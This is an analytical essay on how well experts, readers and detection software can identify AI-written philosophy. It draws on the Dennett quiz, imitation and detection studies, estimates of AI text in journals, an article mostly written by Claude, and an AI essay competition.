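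$$P = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x - d')\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx$$

Here $x$ is the strength of the impression that the real answer makes, and $\varphi(x-d')$ is its probability density. $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a given machine answer makes a weaker impression than $x$. With five options, the judge is right only if all four machine answers make weaker impressions, so this probability is raised to the fourth power. The integral averages the result over every possible strength.

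When $m = 5$, a $d'$ of about 1.04 gives the experts' score of 50.8 per cent. For two options, the formula reduces to $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, so the same $d'$ gives $\Phi(0.74)$, or about 77 per cent. The same method converts the other scores, and the table includes the researchers' prediction for comparison.

| | Five options | Two options, know-or-guess model | Two options, signal detection |
|---|---|---|---|
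| Ordinary participants | 24% | 53% | 55% |
| Blog readers | 48% | 68% | 75% |
| Dennett experts | 51% | 69% | 77% |
| Prediction for experts | 80% | 88% | 93% |

The interval for the experts' average is 4.2 to 5.9 questions, which corresponds to about 71 to 82 per cent in the signal detection column. Choosing a different model changes the estimate by about as much as the uncertainty from having so few experts.

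*A method to integrate and classify normal distributions* also shows that adding options lowers accuracy. In its example, an ideal judge faces texts, sounds or images drawn from the same two distributions each time, and accuracy falls from 74 per cent with two options to 64 with three and 58 with four. Each added option is one more chance for a wrong answer to look best, even though the judge is no worse. Models can also combine the two approaches. Raul, McNally and colleagues (2023), in *Does stochastic resonance improve performance for individuals with higher autism-spectrum quotient?*, modelled people identifying faint letters as choosing the strongest signal if any passed a threshold and guessing if none did.

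Signal detection is the better model, but 77 per cent is an estimated result for a test that nobody ran. The formula assumes that all four machine answers come from the same bell curve, and the picks on the robot question again contradict this. It also treats every question as equally hard, although $d'$ is zero for the robot question and about two for the easiest question when each is calculated separately. Bradley and Massof, who applied their method to face recognition by visually impaired people, estimate a separate difficulty for each item. They also warn that a different signal detection model can yield a different $d'$ from the same data.

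### How "half the time" misleads

The experts had some ability to tell Dennett from the machine. They were right half the time, two and a half times as often as they would have been by guessing. That is equivalent to scoring about 77 per cent in a two-option test, which would be respectable. Vice's headline claim that the AI "successfully impersonates" Dennett fits the answers on robots and free will much better than the other eight.

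The experts did even better as a group. On eight of the ten questions, at least as many experts chose Dennett's answer as chose any machine answer. If the 25 had submitted their most popular answer to each question, they would have scored eight out of ten, barring ties, which is what the researchers had predicted for the average individual.

The phrase can also make the experts sound better than they were. When an expert picked an answer as Dennett's, the choice was wrong about half the time, even though the expert knew that exactly one of the five was real. This is too unreliable to settle who wrote a disputed paragraph, and Strasser is right to conclude that human judgement can no longer identify machine text "beyond doubt". Labelling texts one at a time is harder than choosing between two, because the judge has nothing to compare each text with. An expert with a $d'$ of 1.04 and no bias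 towards either label would label about 70 per cent of texts correctly.

Strasser reports that the first version of GPTZero, a program for detecting machine-written text, judged all forty of DigiDan's answers to be human-like. This result doesn't show whether GPTZero could recognize human writing, because a detector that calls every text human would also pass all of Dennett's answers.

The experts' score may not carry over to longer texts. The quiz answers were short, and their random order prevented judges from connecting one answer with another. The experts could instead have read five complete interviews, each with ten answers from a single source. If every answer had given an independent impression of the same quality, $d'$ would have grown by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, to about 3.3, and the experts would have identified the real interview more than 95 per cent of the time. That estimate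 is surely too high, because errors like the one on robots came from a shared expectation about Dennett and wouldn't simply average out. But it suggests that much of DigiDan's success depended on brevity. The experts also couldn't ask follow-up questions, such as how a machine that lacks beliefs can want to win at chess.

### The missing human imitator

The experts compared Dennett's writing only with DigiDan's. No human tried to imitate him, so we don't know how much the experts struggled because DigiDan imitated him well and how much because any author is hard to recognise from a paragraph.

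Suppose a Dennett scholar had written four answers to each question in Dennett's style, at the same length. If the experts had again picked the real Dennett answer 51 per cent of the time, DigiDan would have been about as hard to detect as a well-informed human imitator. If they had picked it only 30 per cent of the time, the scholar's answers would have been much more convincing than DigiDan's, and 51 per cent would look like a fair success at spotting machine text. If they had picked it 70 per cent of the time, DigiDan's answers would have been more convincing than the scholar's, a far more striking result than the one we have.

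Passages from Dennett's own books would have been another useful comparison. If experts had preferred them to his quiz answers, this would have shown that those answers were unusual for him, regardless of what the machine could do. The votes on robots hint at this. A human scholar's plain summary of the intentional stance might have drawn those eleven experts away from Dennett as easily as DigiDan's answer did.

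## What gives AI-written philosophy away today

Chatbots tend to produce stock words, predictable sentence patterns and claims too general to check. Detection software and people who often write with chatbots now recognise such text well. Models like DigiDan, which are fine-tuned on a single author's works, show far fewer of these signs. The controlled studies behind these findings tested fiction, journalism and other general prose, but not philosophy.

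### Human imitators and fine-tuned models

The Dennett experiment lacked human imitators, but a later study of literary prose included them. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had writers with graduate degrees in creative writing imitate 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same instructions. For 30 of the authors, they also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the author's complete works, much as Schwitzgebel and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-3 on Dennett's writing.

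The judges were 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific. They compared pairs of excerpts, one written by a human and one by a machine, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they picked the excerpt closer to the author's style and the better-written one. The table shows how often they picked the machine's.

| Readers and question | Chatbot with instructions only | ChatGPT fine-tuned on the author |
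|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mostly report odds ratios, which look more dramatic. Their ratio of 8.16 for the trained writers' verdicts on the style of the fine-tuned model divides the odds of picking the machine excerpt by the odds of picking the human one. If readers pick the machine excerpt with probability $p$, then

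$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

A ratio of 8.16 therefore means $p$ is about 0.74, which matches the probability the researchers give. The same conversion gives the percentages for chatbots that received only instructions.

Fine-tuning also made the excerpts hard for software to detect. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 97 per cent of the excerpts from chatbots that had only been given instructions, 3 per cent of those from fine-tuned models and none of the human ones. GPTZero, whose first version had flagged none of DigiDan's answers, flagged none of the fine-tuned excerpts. Before fine-tuning, the more machine-like Pangram rated an excerpt, the less the trained writers liked it, and clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of this effect. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for almost none of it.

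These results suggest that a DigiDan built on a newer model might imitate Dennett's style better than a human scholar could, and that software would struggle to detect it. They are weaker evidence about whether it would get his philosophy right. The instructions specified the content of each excerpt in detail, so the writers and models didn't have to work out what the author would claim, whereas DigiDan had to come up with both the view and the wording. The readers also compared the models' excerpts only with human imitations, so we don't know how often they would have picked out a paragraph that Atwood really wrote.

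### Signs that experienced readers notice

Someone who has AI write a philosophy paper is more likely to use an ordinary chatbot than a model fine-tuned on one philosopher, and some readers recognise chatbot prose very well. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) paired 150 short non-fiction articles from American publications such as *National Geographic* with 150 chatbot-written articles that had the same titles and subtitles. Readers labelled the articles one at a time as human or AI, without feedback.

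Four readers who rarely used chatbots, or never used them for writing, did little better than chance on the first 60 articles, catching 57 per cent of the AI articles but also flagging about 52 per cent of the human ones. Five readers who often used chatbots for writing caught 93 per cent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the human ones. Confidence was a poor guide to skill, because the inexperienced readers rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average and the experienced readers at 4.4.

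The five experienced readers then judged the other 240 articles. Their majority verdict was wrong on only one of the 300, an AI article, though 150 human articles are too few to rule out a false positive rate of about 2 per cent. Individual readers were less reliable, and wrongly flagged between 1 and 12 per cent of the human articles. One of them caught at least 87 per cent of the AI articles in each of the first three sets, but only 17 per cent when the researchers switched to a newer model, o1-pro. This reader had taken the model's contractions and slang as signs of a human author.

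Readers had to explain each verdict, and the experienced ones mentioned vocabulary in 53 per cent of their explanations, including words that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They mentioned sentence structure in 36 per cent, for example the "not only … but also" pattern or a habit of listing three items. They mentioned grammar and punctuation in 25 per cent, because chatbots make fewer small mistakes than people do. They cited a lack of originality in 24 per cent, and in 22 per cent they noted that every interviewee quoted spoke the same way, a clue that would seldom help with philosophy.

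The inexperienced readers often had the signs backwards. They took any unusual or elaborate word as evidence of AI, expected people to write more correctly than machines, and attributed neutral prose to AI. A philosopher with the same habits would wrongly suspect many colleagues, since academic philosophy is usually formal and neutral. Experienced readers also sometimes mistook human writing for AI because the author used a word like "crucial".

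Software can also count features that few readers would notice. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 human texts, half argumentative college essays and half Wikipedia entries, with 200 that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote on the same topics. ChatGPT used more nouns, more adjectives before nouns, and fewer adverbs and past-tense verbs. Its essays and encyclopedia entries were also more alike than the human ones. ChatGPT-3.5 is an early chatbot, so the exact pattern may not hold for current ones.

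### Style and argument

A word like "crucial" is only a tell, but other signs of AI are faults that a referee would criticise in anybody's paper.

Ross, in *AI ja teadusartikli kujuga objektid* ("AI and objects shaped like research articles"), describes AI-written submissions to an Estonian journal of language and literature. They promise an ambitious study but keep returning to one point, and they cite only the most famous works of the most famous scholars, without quoting them. One kind of submission compares how translators handle technical terms and concludes that they sometimes adapt the foreign word and sometimes translate it piece by piece, which was already stated in the introduction. Ross also explains why the "not X but Y" pattern can pass for reasoning. It seems to reject one claim in favour of a better one, although nobody had a reason to consider X, and Y may still be vague.

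In the comments under Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, philosophers report similar faults. Kenny Easwaran, a journal editor, describes formal notation that authors set up with great care but never use, and arguments that they promise but never give. Graham Harman had recently reviewed an article in which at least half the sentences were little more than lists of terms.

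*IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ideas alone can reveal AI writing. The researchers had language models reduce about a million web documents to outlines. Each item in an outline names a passage's role, such as evaluating an event, and paraphrases its content in a few words. The researchers then trained a detector, also called IdeaLens, on these outlines, using Pangram's verdicts on the original documents as labels. In tests on documents whose ideas and wording came from the same source, the detector caught 91 per cent of AI documents and wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of human ones.

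They also tested documents whose ideas and wording came from different sources. When AI models wrote from detailed outlines of human documents, IdeaLens flagged 7 per cent of the results, while Pangram flagged 92 per cent. When people wrote 50 short stories from AI-made outlines, IdeaLens flagged 68 per cent and Pangram 8 per cent. So Pangram mostly responds to wording, but the content of AI text is often recognisable too.

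According to Rajendhran and colleagues, AI documents more often than human ones contain details that would fit any similar subject and claims that go beyond the evidence. They also tend to leave out drawbacks and unsolved problems. In one example, a human review of a camera warns that a tripod blocks the battery hatch, while an AI review of a speaker praises its "premium audio fidelity". A philosophy essay might do the same by calling a theory "nuanced" without naming a case that the theory gets wrong.

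However, IdeaLens detects how specific and how guarded the individual points are, not how they fit together into an argument. Shuffling the items of an outline would wreck most philosophical arguments, but with the items shuffled, IdeaLens still ranked a random AI document as more likely to be AI-written than a random human one about 99 per cent of the time. It might therefore misclassify an AI-written argument with specific points and openly stated weaknesses as human, whether or not the conclusion followed.

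### How much published philosophy contains AI text

In November 2026, Max Noichl of Utrecht used detection software to estimate how much AI text appears in philosophy papers. *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated* (Noichl 2026) draws on texts of at least 1,500 words from 2021 onwards, including 196 papers from the journal *Philosophers' Imprint*, 372 from the journal *Ergo*, 4,723 from the PhilSci-Archive and 29,954 from the archive of PhilPapers, a large index of philosophy. His main figure covers a sample of 11,954 published papers. The two journals supply only 568 papers, so at least 95 per cent of this sample must come from the archives, presumably as authors' own copies.

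He ran the texts through MELD, an open-source detector that Li, Wan and colleagues built and tested in *MELD* (2026). MELD places each token in a mathematical space that contains eight reference points for human writing and one for each of seven families of language models. A token gets a high score if it lies closer to one of the model points than to the nearest human point. A document's score is the average of its highest-scoring quarter of tokens, which helps MELD detect a short AI passage in a mostly human text. Its training data included scientific passages from before 2021 and AI rewrites of them, to train it to detect differences in style rather than topic.

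Noichl then set a separate threshold for each source, above which text counts as AI, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent on papers from 2021 and 2022. He treated those papers as human because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. Li and colleagues report that, at the same false positive rate, MELD catches 99.7 per cent of texts from four more recent chatbots. In Noichl's main figure, about 12 per cent of the text from 2026 scored above the threshold.

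Some of the flagged text would be false positives. If a share $s$ of the text involves AI, and MELD detects a proportion $d$ of it and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, the flagged share should be $ds + 0.01(1-s)$. With $d = 0.997$, a flagged share of 12 per cent implies that $s$ is about 11 per cent. If MELD detected only 80 per cent of the AI text in philosophy, $s$ would be about 14 per cent. Noichl suspects that MELD is weaker than Pangram on the newest models, but Pangram would have cost around five dollars per paper.

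The false positive rate may also have changed since 2022, because philosophers who read a lot of chatbot prose may have begun to write like it. A threshold based on older papers doesn't reflect that change. Noichl wanted to measure a trend, so he used a looser threshold than he would have used to accuse individuals. Pangram's makers claim a false positive rate of one in 10,000.

Other disciplines seem to use AI more. Li and colleagues, using the same detector and a similar baseline, flagged about 25 per cent of the sections they sampled from scientific preprints from January to July 2026. Weinberg's *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (2026) reports that three economists found AI writing in 29 per cent of American science and engineering dissertations from 2026. That figure includes every dissertation with any AI writing, so it isn't directly comparable with Noichl's, which is a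 share of text.

### Editing, translation and what referees saw

Noichl counted any text that seemed to have passed through a language model, although the title of his post suggests that AI generated 12 per cent of current philosophy. A paper written in Portuguese and translated by a chatbot may get the same score as one written entirely by a chatbot. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), which republished the study, more cautiously refers to "some AI assistance".

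Even light editing can trigger a detector. Rajendhran and colleagues report that Pangram flagged 55 per cent of human essays after a language model had made only minor corrections, and 94 per cent after it had rewritten them without changing the content. Li and colleagues found that MELD classed most of the flagged scientific text as polished or paraphrased, and less than 2 per cent as generated from scratch. These classifications are only estimates, but they suggest that if a detector flags 12 per cent of text, the share of machine-made philosophy could be far lower.

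A flagged article may also contain very little AI text. Leiter Reports (2026) published an analysis of law-review articles from 2026 in which 25 articles showed some sign of AI. Only nine of them had more than 5 per cent AI words, and one, at 65 per cent, seemed mainly AI-written.

This confusion has already harmed authors. *No One Has Run the AI Studies* (Saunders 2026) describes how the economist Ricardo Hausmann used AI to shorten an essay for the *Financial Times*, after which a political scientist posted a scan from the AI detector Pangram that scored it above 70 per cent. The mathematician Zvezdelina Stankova used AI to edit an opinion piece without breaking the newspaper's rules, and a student newspaper printed her score of 33 per cent.

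AI text in a journal also doesn't show that the referees missed it. They may have noticed it and recommended the paper anyway because they thought the argument was good. The author may have told the editor about permitted AI use without the referees hearing of it, or may have used a chatbot to polish the final version after the referees approved the paper. Many of the preprints in Noichl's wider collection may never have gone to a referee.

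Disclosure statements also can't reliably identify AI-written papers, since many authors don't disclose their AI use. Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* reports on a study by Yi Bu and Yongyuan He of more than a million papers. Most papers with suspected AI text didn't disclose it, whether or not the journal had an AI policy. Papers from non-English-speaking countries contained more suspected AI text, which may be because their authors used AI to translate, but the method couldn't distinguish text that AI had polished from text it had generated.

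### What a referee can do with a suspicion

In July 2026, Daily Nous advised referees who suspect AI to remember that they may be mistaken, or that the journal may allow the author's use of AI. It then advised them to stop refereeing, because the suspicion may unfairly affect their verdict, and to send the editor a few suspicious passages with a brief note on what seems wrong with each. It advised against uploading the manuscript to a detector, since this may breach confidentiality and the results may be inaccurate.

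The best detectors now seem more accurate than this advice implies, at least on long English texts, but confidentiality is still a good reason for a referee not to use one. The advice to stop refereeing also makes sense, because a referee who suspects AI can no longer judge the paper's quality blind.

The same post quotes a philosophy professor who, after about 20 minutes with a submission in their own field, was "completely convinced" that AI had written most or all of it. The editor was not convinced, so the professor, who rejected the paper, still had to write comments for the author. We don't know who was right. The professor was an expert in the topic, but in the study by Russell and colleagues, skill at detecting AI text came from frequent use of chatbots for writing. Even the inexperienced readers in that study felt confident.

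Some philosophers who commented think that whether AI wrote a paper seldom matters in practice. Every paper Daniel Greco had so far suspected of being AI-written had serious faults, so he could recommend rejection without mentioning AI. Easwaran had suspected about a dozen submissions and thought only one was promising enough to send to a referee. He estimated that about half of the dozen argued that AI can't be a knower or give testimony.

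These editors and referees could report only the papers they suspected. A good AI-written paper would raise less suspicion, especially among readers who look for empty prose, so these reports can't show that AI-written papers are always bad or always noticed. Easwaran recognised one suspicious submission only after a referee had commented on it.

Eli Alshanetsky objects that without a reliable check, editors will enforce rules against AI through suspicion. He expects them to trust established names and to suspect unknown authors who write in a second language. One commenter who isn't a native speaker said that using AI to correct grammar can make a human paper look AI-generated. Another replied that the prose looks that way because AI did generate it. Both may be right, since a model can write the prose for an argument the author came up with.

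People also disagree about whether referees should know when an author has declared AI use. One commenter said that knowing would help him decide how carefully to check the author's citations. Another answered that referees should decline a paper if they can't judge it without knowing what tools the author used. The argument on Daily Nous that human authorship is evidence in a text's favour supports the first view.

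### False accusations among 1,000 submissions

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 submissions, and AI wrote 120 of them. This share matches Noichl's 12 per cent, but only as an illustration, because his figure measures text rather than submissions. Suppose also that a reader flags 75 per cent of the AI papers and 25 per cent of the human ones, which is a little better than the Dennett experts would probably have done at labelling single answers.

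The reader flags 90 AI papers and 220 human ones, so 71 per cent of the flagged papers are human. In general, if AI wrote a share $b$ of the papers, and a reader flags a proportion $d$ of these and a proportion $f$ of the human papers, then

$$\text{human share of flagged papers} = \frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b) + d\,b}$$

The table repeats the calculation for two better readers. The first catches 87 per cent of AI texts with a false positive rate of 5.6 per cent, which were the averages for Russell and colleagues' five experienced readers over all 300 articles. The second catches 75 per cent with a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

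| AI papers caught | False positive rate | AI papers flagged | Human papers flagged | Human share of flagged papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 90 | 220 | 71% |
| 87% | 5.6% | 104 | 49 | 32% |
| 75% | 1% | 90 | 9 | 9% |

The reader with the 25 per cent false positive rate labels 750 of the 1,000 papers correctly, fewer than the 880 that someone would get right by calling every paper human. If AI had written half the submissions, only 25 per cent of the papers this reader flagged would be human, so with the same skill, a much larger share of the reader's accusations are false when AI papers are rare. Lowering the false positive rate from 25 to 1 per cent would reduce the number of wrongly suspected authors from 220 to about nine, even if the reader caught no more AI papers.

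## Expert verdicts on essays and papers by newer models

Philosophers have judged newer models' work in a small blind study and at the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, and the results of an essay contest are due in January 2027. They assessed the work's quality, not whether an AI wrote it. Participants in the blind study credited AI answers with originality, and the journal published an article that an AI had mostly written. But a philosopher supplied the article's thesis and corrected some of its errors, so its publication doesn't reflect the model's work alone.

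Nobody seems to have repeated the Dennett experiment with a newer model, so there is no current figure to compare with the experts' 51 per cent. Researchers couldn't simply reuse the old quiz, because Dennett's ten answers have been online since 2022 and a newer model may have been trained on them, along with discussions of which answers were his. Dennett died in 2024, so a new quiz would need another philosopher as well as new questions. Any change in the score could then come from the new author as easily as from the new model.

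### Originality in blind ratings

Sixteen philosophers, including students and scholars, gave quite different verdicts in interviews and in blind ratings in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025). In yearly interviews from 2023 to 2025, they moved from resisting AI to accepting it as a tool, and then to a more principled criticism based on understanding, embodiment and responsibility. In the blind ratings, Weinberg reports, they credited AI with kinds of originality usually associated with human philosophers.

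The researchers call this a failure of expectation calibration, meaning that the participants didn't update their beliefs about AI as its performance improved. Weinberg suggests that defensive goalpost-moving and inconsistency may partly explain it.

The interviews and the ratings may not conflict, though both readings assume they do. Someone who expects dull answers and then rates them as original should revise that expectation. But someone who objects that an AI has no body and can't take responsibility for its claims isn't predicting anything about the answers, so a high rating gives them no reason to drop the objection. They can consistently think that an answer is original and that whatever wrote it has no understanding.

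A rating for originality also depends on what the rater has read. A language model can reproduce an argument from an obscure article in its training data, and a rater who doesn't know the article will think the argument is new. This can happen with a human author too, but no human has read as much text as a language model is trained on.

With 16 raters, a study can reliably detect only large differences. Suppose the researchers subtracted each rater's average score for human answers from their average for AI answers. They would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of three quarters of a standard deviation, where the standard deviation measures how much the gap varies between raters, and they would often miss a smaller one. So if a study of this size found no difference, AI answers could still be noticeably worse or better.

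### Ranking AI ideas against an encyclopedia

The AI researcher Jacob Pfau proposed a test of originality that doesn't rely on the judges' own knowledge of the literature. He set out the rules in *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, a question on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. Under the rules, he would recruit three judges in late 2025, each with a philosophy degree or studying for one. Each judge would read summaries of four ideas, three from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and one from an AI. The encyclopedia ideas would be unfamiliar to the judge, and the summaries would explain what earlier philosophers had thought, so that the judge could see what each idea added.

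Each judge would then rank the four ideas by how impressed they would be if a peer had come up with them. The AI would pass with a judge if its idea ranked third or better, and it would need to pass with two of the three judges.

The summaries, each less than a page long, would remove most stylistic tells. Judges would never see the model's prose, so they couldn't be annoyed by its overuse of "crucial" or lists of three. Pfau also planned to word the summaries so that the source wasn't clear. If a judge recognised the AI's idea anyway, the verdict would still count, because the test concerns quality. However, a person who summarises a vague idea may make it clearer than it was.

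Third out of four is a lower bar than "encyclopedia-worthy" suggests. If a judge passes the AI with probability $q$, and the judges' verdicts are independent, the probability that at least two of the three pass it is

$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3 = 3q^2 - 2q^3$$

If AI ideas were exactly as impressive as the encyclopedia's, each would come last a quarter of the time, so $q$ would be 0.75 and the AI would pass the test 84 per cent of the time. The table shows estimates for weaker AI ideas, using the same signal detection model as for the Dennett experts.

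| How often a judge would prefer the AI idea to one encyclopedia idea | Chance of passing with one judge | Chance of passing the test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 84% |
| 28% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 39% | 33% |
| 10% | 22% | 12% |

An AI whose ideas lost 72 per cent of direct comparisons would therefore have an even chance of passing. Its real chance might be higher, because Pfau intended to pick encyclopedia ideas of varying interest, and the AI has to beat only the least interesting of the three. But the encyclopedia covers ideas that philosophers considered worth recording, and beating even one of them would be an achievement for most philosophy students. One of Pfau's examples is the distinction between evidential and causal decision theory, two rival accounts of rational choice that philosophers have debated for decades.

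The rules also allowed a lot of human help. Pfau could use any amount of prompting or fine-tuning, as long as the prompts contained no ideas from the same subfield. He would choose the AI ideas most likely to succeed, in consultation with the previous judge. A pass would therefore show that the model could sometimes produce an impressive idea and that people could pick it out.

Traders on Manifold put the chance of a pass at 15 per cent, but their forecast is no substitute for the judges' rankings.

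### An article written mostly by Claude

A journal article is a harder test than a one-page idea, because the author must develop an argument at length and deal with earlier work in detail. In the summer of 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had mostly written. Its only listed author is Simon Goldstein, an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Hong Kong.

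In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" who writes with a PhD student, as happens in some fields. He supplied the thesis, focused the topic and developed some of the arguments. He also edited some of Claude's writing, corrected some errors and approved the drafts, and Claude did the rest.

Goldstein has described who did what in his article, although we have to take his word for it. That is much more than we can learn about a paper from a detector. The 12 per cent estimate that Daily Nous republished, for example, doesn't show whether the AI developed an argument or corrected the grammar.

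The journal knew about Claude's role when it published the article. Goldstein and the editor in chief, Jason Brennan of Georgetown University, both described the publication as an experiment, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*. But the article mentions Claude in the acknowledgments, which the journal's layout places at the end, so a reader who hadn't heard the news could read the whole argument believing it was Goldstein's.

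The editor's knowledge makes the publication weaker evidence of quality. When a journal accepts an ordinary article, we can assume that the editor thought the argument good enough. An editor who sees an article as an experiment might also publish it so that the profession can learn from the reaction. Brennan may well have held the article to the usual standard, but publication alone doesn't show that he did.

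The referees' verdicts would be the more useful evidence, but how useful depends on whether they knew about Claude's involvement. A referee who recommended the article without knowing would have judged its quality nearly blind. One who knew might have been more lenient out of curiosity or searched harder for faults.

We also can't infer from a single publication how often such a method works. Other philosophers may have supervised a chatbot just as closely and had their papers rejected, and they have little reason to announce it. Kenny Easwaran's experience as an editor suggests a low success rate, but the authors he suspected may have put in much less work than Goldstein.

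The journal has since banned AI-authored content. Associate editor Seth Lazar of Johns Hopkins University shared the new policy on X. Its premise is that academic journals both spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers. According to the policy, as quoted by Daily Nous, there are many other ways to share knowledge but few ways to certify talent. An article that Claude mostly wrote is poor evidence of what its listed author can do without Claude, even if every argument in it is sound. So the ban doesn't imply that the editors had come to think badly of Goldstein's article. The policy resembles the argument on Daily Nous that a journal's imprimatur is evidence about the quality of a text, but it treats publication as evidence about the author.

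### How human help changes a long text

Human help matters more in a long text than in a short one, because a long argument has more places to go wrong. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model makes a serious mistake in 5 per cent of the steps of an argument, and that a human editor catches four out of five mistakes. If the model's error rate is $e$, the editor catches a share $c$ of the errors, and mistakes are independent, an argument of $n$ steps comes out free of serious mistakes with probability

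$$\bigl(1 - e(1-c)\bigr)^n$$

| Length of argument | Without an editor | With an editor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 90% | 98% |
| 20 steps | 36% | 82% |

The editor raises the short argument's chances by 8 percentage points and the long one's by 46. Real mistakes tend to cluster, and referees forgive some of them, so these numbers shouldn't be taken literally. But they show how an editor who "corrected some errors" can do a small share of the work on an article and still account for much of its success.

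Choosing among drafts has a large effect too. If the quality of a model's essays follows a bell curve, the best of 20 will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations better than the typical essay. People can't pick out the best one perfectly, so the real gain is smaller. If the selector's ratings have a correlation of $r$ with those of the eventual judges, the expected gain is

$$r \times E_n \times \sigma$$

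where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and $E_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.0 for four drafts, 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100. With a correlation of 0.5, choosing from 20 drafts yields an essay about 0.9 standard deviations above average, which would beat roughly 82 per cent of the model's output. A selector whose taste had nothing in common with the judges' would gain nothing, however many drafts they read.

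For this reason, the same model may look impressive when a good philosopher uses it and poor when anyone else does. The good philosopher helps by recognising a promising draft, even without writing any of it. If the model could rank its own drafts as well as the philosopher does, it could achieve the same gain alone, using only computing time.

The thesis is the hardest contribution to measure. Strohmaier, summarising the case for scepticism, says models tend to dwell on minor technical points and struggle to produce truly innovative insights. He adds that a language model can need so much hand-holding to produce a paper that one may doubt whether it was worth the effort. A supervisor who supplies a good thesis and keeps the paper focused on it makes up for these weaknesses. Goldstein's article is therefore better evidence that Claude can develop a philosopher's idea under supervision than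 that it can find an idea worth developing.

Philosophers also discard drafts and get corrections from supervisors, colleagues and referees, so giving a machine such help doesn't in itself make the comparison with human work unfair. It is a problem when the machine's text has had more help than the human text, or when nobody knows how much either had. A better test would give a supervisor the same thesis and the same number of hours to work with Claude and with a PhD student, then send both papers to referees who didn't know which was which. Sending out the unedited drafts as well would show how much of each paper's quality came from the supervisor.

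The Dennett experiment avoided most of these problems, because nobody selected or corrected DigiDan's answers for quality. But each answer was a single paragraph, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model can sustain an argument.

### The AI Philosophy Competition

Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore and Elliott Thornley organised the first AI Philosophy Competition to gauge what AI can do in philosophy in a way other philosophers can inspect. Each entrant may submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. The rules allow some human guidance, and the results are due at the end of January 2027.

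Each entrant must also submit a methodology report explaining how they produced the essays. If the reports are detailed, readers will see whether a winning entrant supplied the thesis, how many drafts the model wrote and whether a person or another model chose among them. Of the $11,000 in prize money, $5,000 is for creative methods, which gives entrants a reason to describe theirs well. But the reports are the entrants' own accounts, and because the essays must be primarily AI-generated, someone who rewrote half of one has a motive to understate their editing.

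Some entries may involve almost no human guidance. The organisers accept essays from AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own, if a human custodian gives a real name and email address. The custodian can handle the submission without counting as the philosophical author. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) describes the first request for help that Weinberg had received from an AI agent. The agent, which called itself Clips, had generated an essay of about 2,300 words and requested help entering it because it was having trouble with the custodian rule. Such an essay could avoid the problem of human editing, but whoever set up the agent could have given it a topic, a thesis or detailed instructions on how to write philosophy.

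Even if nobody edits the essays, the prizes will go to highly selected texts. If 100 entrants each chose their best essay from 20 drafts, the winner would be one text out of 2,000, and it could be excellent even if the typical draft was poor. That is a reasonable way to run a contest, since we also remember philosophers for their best work. But a referee can't use the winning essay to predict how good the next AI-written submission will be.

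The *AI Philosophy Competition* has announced twelve judges, including David Chalmers, and the organisers said they would add more. Two of them, Easwaran and Daniel Greco, had found that the submissions they suspected of being AI-written were mostly or always weak. The contest should give them a better view of what the technology can do at its best, because they will see essays that somebody thought good enough to compete for a prize.

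One worry is that the panel leans towards technical philosophy. Branden Fitelson, Easwaran and Christian Tarsney work on probability or decision theory, Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne on metaphysics, and Herman Cappelen, Matthew Mandelkern and Rachel Sterken on language. Hilary Greaves and Jake Nebel work on ethics, but often with formal methods. None of the twelve is known mainly for the history of philosophy, aesthetics or the continental tradition of thinkers such as Hegel and Heidegger.

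The effect on the results could go either way. Strohmaier considers decision theory and formal epistemology among the most promising areas for AI, so a panel that enjoys such work may reward what the models do best. Entrants know the judges' names and may choose their topics accordingly. But these judges are also unusually well equipped to spot a failed proof or formal notation that is introduced and never used. They might be more likely to miss a subtle misreading of Hegel than a subtle error in decision theory. In either case, a win for a technical essay would be weak evidence about how well AI can interpret a historical text.

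The table compares these cases with the Dennett experiment.

| Case | Who wrote the text | Human selection and editing | Blind judging? | What the judges assessed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett experiment | Dennett and DigiDan | Selection by length, uniform punctuation, no selection for quality | Yes, but judges knew that one answer in five was Dennett's | Which answer was Dennett's | Experts right 51% of the time |
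| Meng and colleagues' study | Humans and AI | Not known | Yes | Quality of answers, including originality | Raters credited AI with originality but denied its philosophical standing in interviews |
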